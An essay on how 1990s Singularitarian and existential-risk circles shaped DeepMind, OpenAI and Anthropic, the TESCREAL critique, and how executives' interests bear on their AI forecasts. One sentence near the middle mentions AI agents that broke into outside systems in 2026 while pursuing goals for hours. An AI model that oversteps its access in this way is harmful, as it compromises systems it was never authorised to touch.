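Amodei delayed a training run in 2026 because of a worry that a small group of people had shared thirty years earlier. They argued by email and had very little money. Some of them later met the investors and scientists who built the AI industry and introduced them to the group's ideas and vocabulary.

### From an email list to DeepMind

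Yudkowsky and Bostrom both posted to the Extropians' email list in the 1990s, Bostrom while still a postgraduate in London. Bostrom then took the idea of superintelligence into academic philosophy at Oxford. According to O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), Bostrom's 2014 book became required reading in Silicon Valley. Musk recommended it on Twitter, warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006.

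Yudkowsky started the annual Summits with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who helped pay for them. The Summits ran until 2012, and believers spoke there alongside established scientists and critics. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, spoke in 2007. Horgan calls himself the "token skeptic" of the 2008 Summit. Chalmers spoke in 2009, the year before he published his argument for an intelligence explosion. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year with Mustafa Suleyman.

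Hassabis met Thiel through the Summit, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. Business Insider, drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that he spent a year preparing for the conversation. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he began with the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind, the first significant investment the company received.

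People sometimes exaggerate how much this circle paid for. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, corrected an online post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Shared beliefs also mattered less once DeepMind needed expensive computers. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of a history of DeepMind, Musk had invested in the company and tried to buy it. But Hassabis sold it to Google in 2014, mainly because Google could promise enough computing power.

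Kurzweil and Diamandis launched Singularity University in 2009 to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name and the Singularity Summit to the university, and a month later it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The optimists therefore kept the word "Singularity", which may help explain why people who fear superintelligence now rarely use it.

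### Past the event horizon

Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit to make AI benefit humanity. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. By then Yudkowsky wanted such companies to stop. Former OpenAI executives, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

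The people who run these companies now use the movement's vocabulary in public. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon". Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated debate on social media about whether humanity had passed it. Fortune's reading confuses Vinge's unpredictable future with Good's intelligence explosion, as people have done since the 1990s. Altman doesn't seem to mean that the future is unpredictable, because the same essay forecasts what AI will do over the next few years. Hassabis was a little more cautious in June 2026, when he predicted that in ten years people will realize they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

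Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, say that the Singularitarian movement fell out of fashion but still influences how many technical experts think about AGI. They trace this thinking to Vinge's 1993 essay, including its point that people will compete to have superintelligent machines first. The prospect of a race helps the belief spread. A manager who thinks that AGI is coming soon and will give whoever builds it first an enormous advantage has a reason to try to be first, even if AGI is dangerous. Rivals who see the attempt then have more reason to think that AGI is coming.

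### Believers or salesmen?

Floridi told Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024), in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*, that sincere believers in the Singularity have given way to people who get "power, visibility, fame, money, networking" from the idea. He doubts that Musk, who signed a call for a halt before starting an AI company, really believed in the danger.

But Vinge's point about competition can explain Musk's behaviour without assuming he is a hypocrite. Someone may want everybody to stop and still prefer to be in front if nobody does. This is a convenient view for anyone who wants to own an AI company, but people can sincerely hold convenient views. The two groups also divide less neatly than Floridi suggests. Hassabis and Legg set out to build AGI in 2010, when there was hardly any market for it, so they held the belief before there was much money in it.

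Fisher and Severini quote similar testimony that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave Congress in 2024. She said that people in policy circles often dismiss AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Toner had voted to remove Altman the year before, so she had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer, is more interested in what executives' warnings achieve than in what they privately think. He argues that by predicting catastrophe, executives present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, and that investors who expect "humanity's last invention" stop asking when a company will make a profit. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

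O'Sullivan's main example is Altman's dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI's non-profit board removed him as chief executive over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned, while directors who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes, "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." The episode shows that investors and staff had more power than the board, but not that everyone acted for profit, because the directors risked the company's value by dismissing him.

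O'Sullivan also says that the companies' supposed role as guardians requires "minimal regulation". That is hard to reconcile with the laws he mentions himself, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, which placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models. Grba (2025) says more plausibly, in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a survey of speculation about AI, that the leading companies want licences for AGI that only large firms with strong internal controls could get. The investor Marc Andreessen, who has an interest in the matter because his firm invests in start-ups, likewise accuses chief executives of wanting a "cartel" protected from start-ups.

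A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, partially tested the theory that large AI companies use fear to obtain regulation. It would have required safety testing for the most powerful models and made their developers legally liable for certain harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition is some evidence against the theory, though they may have been waiting for rules that suited them better.

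Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attributes the belief to what rich people want. Horgan describes the book as treating superintelligence, immortality and space colonization all as a demand for endless growth. In a talk about the book, Becker played a clip of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, saying that people who never leave Earth will have to cap their population and energy use. Someone who hates such limits has a motive to believe in a technology that removes them. This would be wishful thinking, which is more common than fraud and harder for the person to notice. The explanation fits the optimists better than Yudkowsky, who expects the technology to kill him.

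### Seven movements in one acronym

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to AGI mainly to ideas. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to spreading intelligence through space, and the Rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the word while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in eugenics.

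Some of the evidence is historical. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of the British Eugenics Society. Grba reports that Bostrom used a racist slur in a 1996 message to the Extropians' list and argued that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologized in 2023, but Grba says he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence.

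Gebru and Torres also object to the idea of intelligence that these movements share. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper that builds on their work, traces that idea to the eugenicists' use of IQ. It argues that the promised utopia leaves out Black and other marginalized people, even though its advocates say it is for everyone. Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism required Singularitarians to want the Singularity for all of humanity, but a small group can sincerely want that and still fail to notice whom its plans leave out. Grba points out that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries.

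Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the seven beliefs in the acronym share real assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to the deaths of people AI could have saved, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about most things. But Brennan says it is a mistake to assume that everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist, for example, may fear AI without being a transhumanist. Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper includes a similar caution.

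Yudkowsky wants a ban and Andreessen wants speed, and the ideas they share can't explain that difference. *Whose Safety?* replies that the threat of apocalypse drives people who hold these ideas to build AGI first. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well but not MIRI, which isn't building AGI. Brennan thinks the dispute with Torres is really about facts, because anyone who expected AI to cause human extinction within thirty years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

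According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some critics think these origins undermine both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. Anyone who claims to speak for humanity should answer the moral charge. The intellectual charge is weaker, since whether a machine can improve its own design doesn't depend on what anyone on the Extropians' list thought about race.

### A myth older than the machines

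In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that belief in the Singularity gives people a false picture of AI. They call it a scandal that a dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. They say many founders and funders of generative AI accepted the myth of the Singularity and built their business strategies around it, although the myth is at least twenty years older than large language models.

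Farrell and Shalizi describe a language model as a "coarse-graining", a summary that keeps the main features of something complicated and discards the rest. A price summarizes information about who wants a product and what it takes to make it, a census summarizes a population, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of human writing. Its users are in effect dealing with the people who wrote those texts, though they seem to be talking only to a machine. Farrell and Shalizi therefore class language models with markets and bureaucracies, as "social technologies" that help people handle more information than any individual could.

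This picture makes it easier to see problems that the myth obscures. Engineers who train a model to do well on average accept worse results in unusual cases, so the model may serve small groups badly without any sign of it. In an earlier *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) called it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss such models as intelligent agents.

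That account explains what the models learn from better than it explains what they now do. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 worked towards a goal for hours, whether or not one calls them intelligent. The account also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Farrell and Shalizi say that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, which no single mind directed. James Evans, a co-author of the *Science* article, has since argued that an intelligence explosion is already under way among groups of people and machines. The account is therefore a better objection to the idea of one godlike machine than to that of very fast progress.

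Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* offers a Marxist explanation of why the industry's leaders found the myth attractive, a question Farrell and Shalizi say little about. In Marxist theory, people in a market economy often mistake relations between human beings for independent things that control them. Of Vinge's four routes to the Singularity, the one with autonomous machines fits this habit best, and the essay suggests that this is why it won. A simpler explanation is that computers improved much faster than brain implants or biological enhancement. The essay also says that the industry's leaders "seem to passionately believe" the story, while Floridi says the opposite.

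### What a motive can prove

Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and then the head of an AI company announces that it will. If he was 90 per cent likely to say so if it were true, and 80 per cent likely if it were false, your estimate should rise only to about 22 per cent. If the same announcement came from someone with nothing to sell, who was 80 per cent likely to make it if it were true and 20 per cent likely if it were false, your estimate should rise to 50 per cent.

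A financial interest can therefore make testimony almost worthless, but it doesn't turn the testimony into evidence for the opposite view. To bring the estimate below 20 per cent, a critic needs evidence about the machines. And executives are not the only people with interests:

| Speaker | Position | What the speaker gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Superintelligence is close | Helps OpenAI to attract investors and staff |
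| Andreessen | Fear of AI is naive or self-serving | Strict rules would burden companies his firm backs |
| Yudkowsky | Governments should forbid the research | MIRI depends on donors who share the fear, but has no AI product to sell |
| Hinton, since leaving Google | AI may threaten human survival | Gave up a job, and gets public attention |

Hinton is the hardest case for the argument that self-interest explains the belief. Fisher and Severini report that he left Google in May 2023 because of his fears about AI, and signed a public warning about the risk of extinction the same month. He was already the most cited researcher in computer science and hardly needed the attention. A better reason not to rely on his fear alone is his own remark that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament more than in their technical views, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

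The argument also has to work for companies that play down the danger. If critics treat a warning as evidence that a company wants to look powerful, and reassurance as evidence that it wants to sell its products, nothing an executive says could count against their theory. Floridi makes the same complaint about Singularitarians. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, notes that longtermism can lead people either to criticize AGI as an existential risk or to present it as necessary for humanity's future. Anyone who explains the belief by money should therefore say in advance what a self-interested company would not do, such as accept a limit on its work that hurts its business. By that test, the companies' opposition to SB 1047 supports the critics, and Anthropic's six-week delay counts slightly against them.

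Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, examining both the arguments and the interests behind them. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered the power of large technology companies. The lack of support is a more direct criticism of the belief than anything about its funding. But they searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents and measurements of 2026, and they left out preprints, where AI researchers publish much of their technical work. They also credit Andreessen and Thiel with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen ridicules the fear of it.

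### What AI researchers expect

A survey can reach many experts who don't run companies. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or something as bad was 5 per cent, but about two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Few can have shared Kurzweil's certainty, and most did not dismiss the danger as Floridi does.

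These figures are less reliable than they look. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which ought to follow soon after they can do every task. The combined answer was 2116, nearly seventy years after the date given for every task. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers they invited took part, and those most interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The survey came from AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI had once funded, so people close to the movement chose the questions.

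In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents, who were mostly academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI. This doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because researchers may expect somebody to find new methods. Academics have interests too. The prospect of AGI brings their field students and grants, but some work on methods that the large companies have pushed aside, and they may hope the companies' approach will fail. Both surveys predate the results of 2026, and the same people might answer differently now.
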